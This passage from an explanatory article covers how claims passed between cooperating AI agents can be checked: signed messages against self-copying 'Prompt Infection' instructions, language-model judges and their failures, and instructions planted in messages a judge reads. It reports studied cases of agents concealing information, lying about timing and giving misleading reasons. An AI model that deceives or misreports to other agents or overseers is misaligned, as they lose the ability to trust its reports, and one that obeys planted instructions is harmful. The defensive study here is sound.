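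| Instruction that copies itself (Prompt Infection) | No, each infected agent signs the message it passes on |
| Old but genuine message sent again | Only if the signed text includes a date or version |

They would also help to keep substituted text off an honest agent's record.

A signature can show that an order to merge is genuine, but not that its sender has the authority to give it. The A2A protocol lets an agent pause a task until it gets authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the protocol's draft rules, under which agents must not treat the pause as permission to do anything, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages.

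### When the checker is a language model

Most of these checks eventually require comparing two pieces of text, and another language model usually does this. In the study of failed tasks by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 judged all 11 models, including itself, so its perfect score on the task with the nonexistent file comes from its own verdicts. Xu, Yu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 cases. They agreed 97% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned implicit concealment, which the model flagged more readily than people did.

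Asking the same judge several times is a poor safeguard. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models checked the steps of mathematical solutions. On altered problems, majority voting over repeated answers cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.3% to 32.0%, apparently because the votes reinforced a bad rule of thumb. Voting was more useful after researchers trained a model for the task.

Verification is safer when the language model judge has less to decide. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that begins with mechanical questions, such as whether the agent called a certain tool and with what inputs. It sends only claims that need interpretation to a language model. Such a checker would test "the agent ran the full suite at 3pm" mechanically and leave "the failures are minor" to the model.

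A model judge may also follow instructions planted in the message it is checking. Showing it only the extracted claim and the relevant record, without the sender's wording, should reduce that risk.

### Claims that no record covers

Some claims can't be checked against anything outside the sender. The testing agent might say it left out the afternoon run because it thought the coding agent had already seen the log. The log can't show whether that was the reason. The agents in *Trilemma* that gave true but misleading reasons pose the same problem. For such claims, the sender's internal signals may be the only evidence, and a probe's result can reflect an instruction rather than an intention.

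Promises are a little easier to check. Nobody can verify "I will rerun the tests before release" when the agent writes it, but the coding agent can hold the release until there is a receipt for the new run.

Many facts are private only because nobody recorded them. In the stories that Yan and colleagues used, a server log of each private message's delivery time would have exposed the lie about when a report arrived. If the testing agent works in a temporary environment that keeps no log, its operator can add one.

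The coding agent can also run the tests itself. This will show whether the parser works now, which is what the coding agent needs to know before it merges, though it won't reveal the testing agent's motives.
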